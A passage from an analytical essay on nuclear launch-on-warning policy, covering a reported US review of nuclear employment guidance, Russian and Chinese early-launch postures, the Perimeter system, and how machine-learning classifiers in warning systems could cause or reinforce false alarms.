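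Colby spoke at STRATCOM's annual symposium in Omaha a few hours later. He said there was "no announcement of any kind of change" and that the Pentagon would not release the review to the public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), which draws on an audio recording of the speech. He described the review as a fresh look at the employment guidance. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told reporters the same day that declaratory policy had not changed.

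Kadlec had disclosed the review to Congress in March, so the August speech previewed its likely results rather than announcing a new order. Breaking Defense nevertheless treated the speech as the announcement of the review.

Correll's assurance covers only declaratory policy, which is what a government says in public about when it might use nuclear weapons. A president could rewrite the secret guidance on launching under attack without changing declaratory policy. But neither Colby nor Correll is reported to have said anything in Omaha about changing that guidance, and Colby's other remarks are evidence against a restoration. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports Colby's view that fear of the consequences would deter any country capable of a mass attack on the United States, and that a regional war was the greater worry. Colby also called for secure second-strike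 forces, meaning forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack. An official planning to rely on launch on warning would probably argue instead that a mass attack was likely and that the forces might not survive it.

Colby has held this view for a long time. Klippenstein quotes a 2011 article in which Colby wanted the United States to be able to carry out an annihilating strike even after an enemy had tried to disarm it. Klippenstein reasonably finds the passage chilling, but it describes riding out an attack before retaliating.

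In September 2026 Colby gave the Senate committee written testimony for a closed session. According to Klippenstein, who published the document, Colby wrote that the Pentagon was "increasing" the options available to the president for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency". Colby's Omaha speech suggests that he meant limited strikes, though "responding effectively" is broad enough to cover almost anything, including a launch under attack. He had told the Omaha audience, "It's not taking away options for the president. It's adding credible options." If he meant this literally, the existing option to launch under attack is unchanged.

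### Whether new guidance exists

The review is meant to lead to new employment guidance from the president, and only that guidance could change the role of launch under attack in the war plans. In September, Liang (2026) reported in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that the review was still going on. By law the executive branch must give Congress a summary of any changes 60 days before carrying them out. For new guidance to be in force by 5 December 2026, Congress would have had to receive the summary by 6 October.

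That is possible, but no announcement of it is known. The lack of an announcement doesn't show that it didn't happen, because the guidance is secret and the Arms Control Association expects that even the required report may describe the changes in muted terms. It is therefore unknown whether the new guidance mentions launch under attack, or will once it exists. STRATCOM would also need time to turn any new instruction into strike options, so the plans in the president's Black Book probably still reflect earlier guidance.

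### Regional options and launch on warning

Suppose that China, losing a war over Taiwan, exploded one small nuclear weapon over an American naval group. Colby wants more options for this situation. The president would know from the explosion itself that a nuclear attack had happened. No American silo would be under threat, so the president and advisers could take hours or days to choose a reply and lose nothing by waiting. The reply might be a single bomb from an aircraft or a low-yield warhead from a submarine.

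A president deciding whether to launch on warning would have only minutes, and no explosion would yet have confirmed the attack, so the main danger is a false warning. The main danger of regional options is that a president deliberately uses one in the mistaken belief that the war will stay small.

Reporters can confuse changes to launch under attack with changes to other nuclear options because the same secret document governs both. Obama's instruction to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack was part of the 2013 employment guidance, so news that Trump is revising "the employment guidance" could suggest that he is revising that instruction. He may be, but most of what a president can change in the guidance has nothing to do with early launch. The word "option" is also ambiguous, since it covers both launch under attack and, for example, dropping a single bomb on a Chinese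 port. Readers therefore can't tell from a report that the president is getting more options whether those options involve early launch.

The two situations are linked in one way, because a president who used a regional option would be sending nuclear weapons towards a country with its own warning sensors, and that country's leaders would have to decide whether a larger attack was coming.

### Less emphasis on destroying enemy missiles

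Damage limitation includes the counterforce mission that Obama kept in 2013, which requires forces that can fire at short notice. The Arms Control Association also counts intercepting missiles in flight and disabling them without explosives as damage limitation.

If Trump's guidance relaxed the requirement, American planners would have one less reason to want a prompt launch, because launching quickly would be less useful for winning an exchange. The other reason, the vulnerability of the silos, would remain, and a president warned of an attack on them would have no more time to decide than before.

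The larger effect would be on Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that damage limitation gives both countries a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. The United States had the same fear in the 1970s. The argument seems right as far as it goes, because an adversary who felt sure of keeping enough missiles after an American strike could wait for proof that the strike was real.

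But Moscow and Beijing would have to believe that the damage limitation requirement had gone, and they have little reason to. By the Arms Control Association's own account, Colby wants to play damage limitation down but not necessarily drop it. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the United States was not giving up the capability against either country. Panda thought the administration was postponing the harder problem of keeping it against both at once. The United States will still have the Minuteman and Trident missiles that could carry out damage limitation strikes, as well as Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence programme. In August 2026, twelve companies were competing to build space-based interceptors for it. A Russian planner might reasonably worry more about an American first strike, followed by a shield against the few Russian missiles that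 survived it, than about what an unpublished review recommended. Russian officials could not easily ask about the review either, because the two governments were not in contact on nuclear arms control that month.

Liang reports that Congress has paid to open more missile tubes on the Ohio-class submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to study and plan for putting extra warheads on the Minuteman missiles. More missiles at sea would make it easier for a president to wait before launching, but more warheads in each silo would make waiting harder and undo the benefit of Obama's change to one warhead per missile. Russia or China would see both measures as a larger threat to their forces.

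### More regional weapons

New tactical weapons would add almost nothing to the pressure on a president to fire the silo missiles early. Most of them would be on aircraft, ships or submarines, and they would not affect the deadline for launching the silo missiles. They might even reduce that pressure a little, because a president who could answer a small nuclear attack with a small reply would have less reason to use the plans for a large one.

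The trouble is what a regional nuclear war would do to the way people read warnings. In the earlier illustration with two sensors that sometimes share a fault, a double alarm meant a real attack 47 percent of the time, given a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack. Now suppose that officers in the middle of a nuclear crisis think the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000. The same double alarm would then look about 99 percent certain:

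(0.001 × 0.98) ÷ (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.000011) ≈ 0.99

If the chance is higher, they are right to be nearly sure. But if the war has only frightened them, and the true chance is still 1 in 100,000, they would be 99 percent sure of something that is no more than about 50 percent likely.

The adversary would face the same difficulty with worse information. Correll wants a variety of launchers in each region partly because it creates "ambiguity" about what is there. An enemy who does not know which missiles are nuclear may be more cautious about starting a war, as Correll hopes, but once war has started, that enemy has to guess whether an approaching cruise missile carries a conventional or nuclear warhead. The United States already has a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, for its Trident submarine missiles. If Russian sensors detected a Trident, Russia could not tell whether it carried the low-yield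 warhead or a larger one, or whether more missiles would follow.

Colby acknowledged this danger in Omaha, where he said that decision time in a regional crisis could be extremely short, and that one side might misread a military move as preparation for an all-out attack and respond on a far larger scale than anyone expected. He concludes that the president needs limited, credible options. One could as easily conclude that both sides should avoid anything that resembles the first minutes of a large attack, including some of the weapons under discussion.

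Drones are another source of pressure to launch on warning, separate from the reported changes. Correll told Congress in March that Ukraine's 2025 drone strike on Russian strategic forces had exposed vulnerabilities that also worried STRATCOM. That same month, unidentified drones flew over Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana, for about a week. Missile-warning satellites don't help against drones launched from nearby. If drones destroyed bombers in the first minutes of a crisis, silo missiles would make up a larger share of the remaining force, and it would be harder to hold fire after a warning of an attack on them.

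### The Pentagon's reasons and its critics

In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a May speech at the National War College, Colby (2026) argued that an opponent fighting close to home may care more about the outcome than Americans do. An ally's territory may be very important to the United States, but the country would survive its loss. A threat to destroy China over it is therefore hard to believe, because China could destroy American cities in return. Colby told the Omaha audience that political leaders faced with such a plan would probably refuse to carry it out. An adversary who expected that refusal might use a small nuclear weapon and count on getting away with it.

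Limited options are supposed to remove that temptation. Correll said that having more of them would "raise the threshold" at which an adversary would consider using nuclear weapons in a region. Kadlec wrote that the aim in a war with China was to deter nuclear escalation, "not to fight and win a nuclear war".

The Arms Control Association would welcome the reported plan to end damage limitation, which it blames for decades of growth in the American and Russian arsenals, but it strongly opposes the plan to build more tactical weapons. The United States already has the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2 warhead, and it is developing two new cruise missiles, one for bombers and one for ships and submarines. The association also asks whether Washington will come to depend on threatening to use nuclear weapons first when it is losing a conventional war. There is some reason to ask, because in 2022 Colby,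 then out of government, recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese forces and on China's defence industry. The 2018 and 2022 posture reviews both left open the option of first use in extreme circumstances.

Supporters of a larger arsenal also object to the plan, because they think giving up damage limitation would make the tactical weapons less frightening. In their view, an enemy will back down after a small nuclear strike only if the United States would also win a bigger exchange. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC it was hard to imagine a study "more out of line" with Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent great again.

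Nobody has fought a limited nuclear war, so all three positions are predictions about how frightened leaders would behave. On the narrower question of early launch, the association has the stronger argument. Less emphasis on striking enemy missiles would relieve some of the pressure to launch early if adversaries believed it, but more nuclear weapons of uncertain type in a war zone would probably restore some of that pressure.

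### What would count as evidence of a restoration

No president removed the option to launch on warning, so "restoration" could sensibly mean only that Trump had ended the policy of not relying on it, or had reversed Obama's effort to reduce its role in planning.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What is known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The text of new employment guidance, or an official summary | That planners may now count on launching before impact | Nothing public; the review was unfinished in September |
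| The advance report to Congress | That launch under attack has a larger role, if the report is that specific | No public version known |
| A statement by Trump, Colby or Correll that names launch under attack | A change of policy, or a denial of one | None known |
| Less money for submarines and command posts meant to survive an attack | A move towards reliance | Officials are still promoting new submarines and command aircraft |
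| Accounts from officers of new exercises or conference scripts | A change in practice, whatever the official policy | None known |

The fourth row counts somewhat against a restoration. In Omaha, Hegseth praised the new Columbia-class submarine and the replacement for the E-4B, the president's airborne command post. A government that meant to fire its missiles before impact would need both less. But earlier administrations began both programmes, and a president can change a secret instruction much faster than the Pentagon can cancel either one.

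The empty cells in the table are only limited reassurance, because Reagan's 1981 order not to rely on launch on warning was top secret, and an order reversing it could be too. A leaked sentence from the guidance would be stronger evidence than everything else in the table. A Minuteman test, a new cruise missile or a speech about readiness would be very weak evidence of a change, because there have been all three under presidents whose policy was not to rely on launching early.

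## Russia's posture and China's move towards launch on warning

If leaders in Moscow or Beijing believed a false warning and launched in response, the missiles heading for the United States would be real. American satellites and radars would both detect them, and the checks that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would confirm an attack. The United States cannot remove this danger by improving its own warning system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States, Russia and China each had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of launching on a false warning. The combined chance would be about 3 in 1,000, and eliminating the American risk would remove a third of it.

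Russia's and China's real shares depend largely on whether each country would launch before the first incoming warhead explodes. The Soviet Union probably would not have, but Russia now reserves the right to do so, and China is building the means to do so.

### What the Soviet Union decided

Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. A government commission settled a dispute between rival missile designers over which weapons to build, known as the "small civil war", by recommending that the country ride out an attack and retaliate from hardened silos. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that this seemed bearable because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet planners wanted only to be sure of hitting a fairly small set of targets. Under the assumptions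 in one Soviet document, about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Geography also made it harder for the Soviet Union to launch early. The United States had radars as far forward as Greenland and Britain, while the Soviet Union had none beyond its own borders. Satellites could detect an attack sooner, but leaders who waited for radar to confirm it would have had little of the missiles' flight time left.

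In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch its missiles during an attack, after the first explosions. The missiles would have to take off while neighbouring silos were being hit, so engineers hardened everything from the electronics to the missile's outer body. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, thought this cost as much as building the hardened silos. His notes appear on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019).

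### An order that launches nothing

The Soviet procedure let leaders react to a warning without firing. In peacetime the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. Once General Staff officers had validated an alarm, the duty officer set up a call that probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. Then they waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They could still decide not to retaliate, for instance if a single missile had arrived and looked like an accident.

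Under this procedure a false alarm becomes evident after half an hour, when nothing has exploded. Podvig therefore considers the alarms of 1983 and 1995 less dangerous than their reputation suggests, and doubts that Yeltsin used his briefcase on the day of the Norwegian launch. A less famous case from January 1978 resembles the NORAD test of the following year. The commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing it to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling anyone. Command centres up to the General Staff received a report of a missile attack from China. Officers cancelled the report about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody had started the launch procedure.

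Other accounts contradict this one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' undated page *Strategic Command and Control*, the Soviet system was built on launch on warning, and Russia kept that posture and exercised it regularly. The page also says the General Staff could fire with or without the politicians' permission. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists launch on warning among three types of strike inherited from the Cold War and sees no reason to think anyone has discarded it. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) says neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever stated explicitly that it preferred to wait rather than launch on warning.

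Podvig's version is more convincing for the Soviet period because it is far more detailed and comes from people who worked on the system, chiefly Khromov and Valery Yarynich, a former missile officer. But he relies on few witnesses, and these two describe a system designed decades ago. In 2019, Podvig said "we don't really know" whether present-day Russia has a launch-on-warning option.

### "Reliable data"

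In June 2020 Vladimir Putin signed a decree listing the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One was the arrival of "reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, this condition was new to formal policy, though officials had hinted at it before.

Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, read the condition as a plain reference to launch on warning. Sokov asked why it covered only ballistic missiles, and what sort of warning would count as reliable, given that the sensors had been wrong before. The revised version of November 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)" of aircraft, cruise missiles,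 drones and hypersonic weapons, provided that they also cross the Russian border. Ballistic missiles do not have to cross the border, so the policy could permit a Russian launch while they were still over the Arctic. The document does not define "reliable" or "massive".

Russia does not have to act when a condition is met. Under the document, the conditions "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, the president makes the decision, and keeping the adversary uncertain is a principle of Russian deterrence. Reagan's 1981 directive had much the same aim. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia. The strike arguably met one of the 2020 conditions, an attack on military sites whose loss would undermine a nuclear response, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

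Putin has been blunter than the documents. In December 2022 he told a press conference in Kyrgyzstan that Russia would respond once its warning system had recorded a launch (Ukrainska Pravda, 2022). The Independent quotes him saying that on such a signal "we launch hundreds of missiles". He did not mention waiting for explosions. Podvig had advised taking an earlier remark of this kind "with a pinch of salt", because better sensors had not changed the geography and Russian leaders would still have too little time.

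Sokov and Podvig disagree more fundamentally about whether Russia can safely wait. Sokov considers its arsenal too vulnerable to ride out an attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, of which about 892 are on land-based missiles. If 15 percent of those land-based warheads survived, as the old planning figure assumed, Russia would still have more than 130, not counting any on submarines. By that measure, Podvig is right that Russia could wait. But Russian leaders might not find that number reassuring if they expected American missile defenses to intercept many of the surviving warheads.

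### Satellites and radars in doubtful condition

Outsiders cannot establish how many of Russia's warning satellites work. Four seemed to be operating in January 2024. In March 2025 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reported that one of these, Cosmos-2546, had stopped working the previous autumn, which seemed to leave three. In December 2025 Podvig could find only one in operation. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported this, but soon afterwards Podvig wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* lists four that may have been working in January 2026, including Cosmos-2546. Four could watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require the full planned set of ten.

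The radars are in better shape, with some gaps. The drone attack of 23 May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars at Armavir. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) reported in August 2026 that it was unclear whether they had resumed work, although the same website's table of radars lists them as operational. Another attack reportedly targeted the radar at Orsk on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether it damaged the radar.

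Podvig is not alarmed by the missing satellites, since Russia managed without any for some years after 2015. That is reassuring only if Russia still waits for explosions before retaliating. If it might launch on warning, a radar operator who gets an alarm when no working satellite is overhead has nothing to check it against. A leader who knows the sensors have blind spots may also be more likely to believe in a crisis that an attack is under way.

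### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a system for sending a launch order after an attack has killed or cut off the leadership. Its command missiles would fly across the country, transmitting the order directly to silos, and the surviving missiles would launch without any action by their crews. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, stresses that Perimeter is one of many channels for sending a launch order. Reserve command posts could issue the order themselves, but only if the leaders had already sent a preliminary command, contact with them had been lost, and an attack had been positively confirmed, for example by nuclear explosions.

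In September 2026 three news organisations published an investigation of one of these posts, a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on procurement records, which show that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military ordered more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. The upgrade is well documented, but Podvig says "reactivated" is wrong because nobody had switched the system off. The Dossier Center found a poster on the unit's history that shows the facility operating throughout. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) put the claim and the correction in the same headline.

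| Claim about Perimeter | What supports it |
|---|---|
| It can deliver a launch order after Moscow is destroyed | Accounts by Soviet participants |
| Russia recently enlarged the Urals bunker | Procurement records |
| Russia shut it down and has now revived it | Nothing; the unit's own chronology contradicts it |
| It can run without human input | A retired general who worked on the upgrade; the ability dates from the 1980s |
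| It normally does run that way | Nothing; a Soviet document shows that it did not in the 1980s |

That document was a complaint that the leadership was neglecting a proposal for automatic operation. Even under the proposal, the Soviet Union would have switched on the automatic mode only in a crisis and would have told the adversary.

Perimeter probably lowers the risk of launching on a false warning. A leader who is afraid of being killed in the first minutes can send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that someone else can retaliate. The weak point is the preliminary command, which Podvig thinks leaders would send fairly readily because it launches nothing. Once they had sent it, a single accidental nuclear explosion and a breakdown in communications might satisfy the remaining conditions. An officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little protection compared with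 an automatic system. Podvig worries less about automation in the bunker than about automation in judging the warning data and deciding on the preliminary command.

Human judgement has been a safeguard at least once. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, but all the others recognised the mistake.

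### China prepares to launch sooner

According to *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025), in its first decades as a nuclear power China had a small force aimed at cities and kept at low readiness. It expected to be hit first and to retaliate later with whatever weapons it had managed to hide.

The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which it calls "early warning counterstrike" in its annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025. According to the report, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" this capability in 2024 and will likely keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

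The evidence covers each part of launch on warning, from detection to firing. Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, according to The Washington Times (2025). Blair's timetable for the United States is about as fast. China also has large ground radars that could check a satellite warning. It has probably loaded solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, into more than 100 silos across fields at Yulin, Yumen and Hami. In December 2024 it fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre. The Heritage Foundation, following the Pentagon, treats this as a sign that China could launch missiles from many silos rapidly.

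China's silos give it a reason to launch early, because a first strike could destroy the missiles in them. The same problem worried American planners in the 1970s. China had about 600 warheads at the end of 2024, against some 3,700 for the United States, according to Breaking Defense (2025), so it has more to fear from losing a hundred missiles in the ground. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

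All of these findings come from one Pentagon report, so the many articles repeating them are not independent confirmation. The report's nuclear section is much shorter than the 2024 edition's. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, attributes this to a new format that concentrates on fresh information, so the Pentagon has not necessarily withdrawn older claims that are missing from the 2025 text. No 2026 edition was known by early December.

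### Retaliating first

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese strategists argue that launching before any enemy warhead has exploded would not break this promise, because the enemy would already have used nuclear weapons first by launching them. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, allows for a rapid counterattack once China has clearly established that enemy missiles are on their way, and treats this as consistent with the pledge.

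This reasoning holds only if the warning is true. If China launched on a false warning, it would start a nuclear war while believing that it had kept its no-first-use pledge. Launch on warning makes keeping the pledge depend on the accuracy of China's sensors. The old posture avoided this risk because China would have retaliated only after a nuclear explosion on its soil, which would leave no doubt about who had struck first.

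Scholars disagree about what is driving the change. Hiim, Fravel and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, attribute it to a fear they find growing in Chinese-language material, that the United States might use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a regional war as the conventional balance there shifts. Each side's efforts to protect itself in a conventional war then look to the other like nuclear preparations, which is what "entangled" means in the title. If they are right, Colby's plans for more regional options will probably strengthen the Chinese case for early launch.

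Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024 that China's build-up, its interest in launching under attack and its talk of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability" raised urgent questions about whether it still aimed only to be able to retaliate. Zhao noted that foreign experts were divided. In China, Niu (2025) presents the policy as a mixture of consistency and adaptation in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*. Asked about the loaded silos, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman avoided the details and accused Washington of seeking a "pretext" to upgrade its own arsenal, according to The Edge Singapore.

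The satellites, silos and salvo tests are good evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning. They are weaker evidence that its war plans now contain the option, and no evidence that it relies on that option. When General Gebara told Congress in April 2026 of a Chinese "policy shift", he went further than the Pentagon report, which described attempts to achieve a capability. China could acquire the ability and still intend to wait, as the United States says it does.

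### A new system and its operators

Warning systems are probably most dangerous when they are new. The Soviet Union formally accepted its warning satellites for service in December 1982, nine months before the false alarm that Petrov rejected. A Chinese officer might be as sceptical of an unproven system as Petrov was, or might trust it after being told that the new satellites are a triumph of national technology.

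American officers learned to identify harmless alarms by dealing with thousands of them. China has published no figures on false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how many its system produces or how its officers handle them. The Pentagon's report also described widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals, which *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) lists among its main revelations. Purges remove experienced officers and may make junior officers less willing to tell a superior that the computer is wrong.

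### When both sides can fire early

Suppose that Russia now has a policy of launching on warning, that a Russian computer falsely reports a massive American attack, and that Russia's leaders launch their missiles 20 minutes later. The American entries below follow Blair's timetable, starting from the Russian launch.

| Minute | Moscow | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Computer reports an attack | Nothing has happened |
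| 20 | Missiles leave | |
| 21 | | Satellites detect a real attack |
| 30 | No American warheads arrive, and leaders realise their mistake | Radars begin to confirm the attack; the president starts to deliberate |
| 37 | | Last moment to order the silo missiles out |
| 47–50 | | Russian warheads land |

Between minutes 30 and 37, the Russian leaders would know they had started a war by accident and could telephone to say so. The American president would have to decide whether to believe a government whose missiles were already on their way. If Russia had kept to the Soviet procedure, the episode would have ended at minute 30 without a launch.

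When one side is prepared to launch quickly, the other also interprets ambiguous events differently. If American officers are confident that Russia would wait for nuclear explosions before launching, they can treat a rise in Russian readiness as a precaution and take an hour to find out more. If they think Russia would launch on warning, the same activity might come minutes before an attack. They would then raise their own readiness sooner, and Russian officers would have to interpret that. Each side would believe it had less time, even though missile flight times had not changed.

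Launch on warning can also encourage countries to build faster missiles over time, because an attacker who expects the enemy's silos to be empty after half an hour has a reason to want missiles that arrive in ten minutes. In the early 1980s the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, whose flight time was so short that Soviet leaders had to choose between firing on the first warning and riding out the strike. Sokov describes two Soviet responses, the partly automated Perimeter launch system and a treaty that removed the Pershings. He doubts that Russia would make concessions as large as those in the treaty again over hypersonic missiles, and does not rule out more automation.

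Defenders of early launch can argue that it deters a deliberate attack, and China, with its smaller force, has some reason to fear a disarming strike. But either side would have to be desperate to attempt such an attack, while a false warning could lead to a launch even when neither side intends to attack. The risk of such an error grows as more countries adopt early launch.

With a third country involved, a launch is more likely to be misread. Minuteman missiles fired at China from the northern United States would fly over Russia, and for some minutes Russian officers would have to judge from the trajectories whether Russia was the target.

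## How AI in warning systems could cause or strengthen a false warning

In any country, computers sort warning data before an officer sees it. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) traces the American practice to the 1950s, when an air defence network called SAGE used large computers to process radar data. By the 1970s, software could distinguish missile plumes from the background in infrared satellite data. Programmers wrote the rules for these systems by hand. Machine learning software, the kind of AI that now attracts most interest, derives its own rules from many examples, and even experts often cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

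AI could cause a false warning by classifying something harmless as a missile. It could also strengthen a false warning from another source, by making one error look like two separate warnings or by leaving out doubts about it. Strengthening a false warning is probably the greater danger, because officers have dismissed thousands of isolated alarms but would find it much harder to dismiss several that seemed to confirm each other.

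### How far AI has got

The United States already uses "classic" AI, meaning software with hand-written rules, to merge early-warning data from several command centres. The Federation of American Scientists reports this in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop with 30 specialists, some of them government officials. The country was probably exploring machine learning too, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

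*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) seems to contradict this. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control. The disagreement is probably over the definition of AI, since the workshop counted hand-written rules as AI and Shanahan apparently did not.

STRATCOM's commanders want to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that AI would give "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping a person "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's nuclear decision. Correll said at the 2026 symposium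 in Omaha that the Pentagon was integrating AI while modernising nuclear command and control, as Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. In these remarks, neither commander proposed that AI should decide whether an attack is real. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the system's critical decision points.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

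On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum on the subject. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". The AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and robustness includes performing well outside the conditions its designers intended. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

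The public text does not mention nuclear weapons or early warning, even to exempt them, so the order to move faster applies to STRATCOM as much as to any other command. A classified annex, which was due by 3 September, may contain separate rules for nuclear systems.

In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities and risks, and called for the United States and China to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. Nineteen days after Trump's memorandum, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the two countries had since publicly agreed to this, and that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on uses such as protecting the nuclear command network from hackers, but the department gave higher priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations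 and office work. Their new assessment concerns the pace of AI adoption and does not withdraw their earlier argument about risk.

By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* was describing the integration as under way without the safety frameworks needed to manage it. Both descriptions can be true if the programme is a low priority but still advancing. The low priority is also less reassuring than it sounds, because intelligence analysis is one of the Pentagon's main uses of AI, and intelligence affects how likely officers think an attack is before any alarm sounds.

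Outsiders do not know whether a machine-learning program now scores live warnings, whether any single program handles both satellite and radar data, or how often such programs make mistakes. The specialists at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance on where AI should be used in nuclear command.

### No real attack to learn from

Engineers train a classifier on many examples labeled with the correct answers. They have no real examples of a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever launched one. They can use missile tests, space launches and simulations instead, but a test usually involves one missile or a few, from a known site, and a simulated attack looks the way its designers expect an attack to look. A program trained on scenarios like the test scenario that reached NORAD's live screens in November 1979 would probably have classified it as an attack, because it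 would have closely matched the training examples.

Engineers can at least measure how often a classifier mistakes a harmless event for an attack, because harmless events are plentiful, but doing so takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. It would have to judge about 300,000 harmless events without an error before they could be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. In the early 1980s, American systems produced about 2,600 false indications a year. At that pace, collecting 300,000 events would take about 115 years.

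Today's sensors collect far more data than earlier ones, and engineers can replay old recordings through a new program. But a thousand recordings of sunlight on the same kind of cloud provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials. A perfect score on peaceful days is also weak evidence of how the program would perform when satellites are being jammed and conventional missiles are in the air.

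### A familiar label for something unfamiliar

AI systems often do badly when the real world differs from their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the categories its engineers gave it. If these are "missile", "sunlight" and "aurora", an object that belongs to none of them still gets one of those labels, sometimes with a very high score. Engineers can add a test that flags unusual inputs, but they have to choose how strict to make it. A stricter test would catch more of these confident errors but would also leave officers with more unexplained objects.

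The older Soviet software made an error of this kind in 1983, when it mistook reflected sunlight for rocket flames. A machine learning system might have done better if its training data had included such reflections, but without them it might have done just as badly.

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 shows a different limit. A program that classified it by speed, shape and altitude might have labeled it a missile, which would have been nearly right about the object but wrong about its purpose. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation that an AI system may lack.

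A war would change many of a classifier's inputs at once. Satellites might fail, operators might move radars, and both sides might fire types of missile that were not in the training data. The classifier is therefore most likely to make new kinds of error during a war, when officers are most ready to believe that an attack is under way.

### Two alarms from one mistake

In the earlier example of dual phenomenology, each sensor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and two independent alarms meant a 91 percent chance that the attack was real.

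Now suppose that one AI program processes the data from both. When it wrongly finds a missile in the satellite data, it tells the radar software where to look and lowers the threshold for a detection there, so that faint noise can count as a missile. Say that a false alarm in one sensor now has a 50 percent chance of appearing in the other as well. With the same 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack, the chance that a double alarm is real becomes

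(0.00001 × 0.98) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.98 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.019, or about 2 percent.

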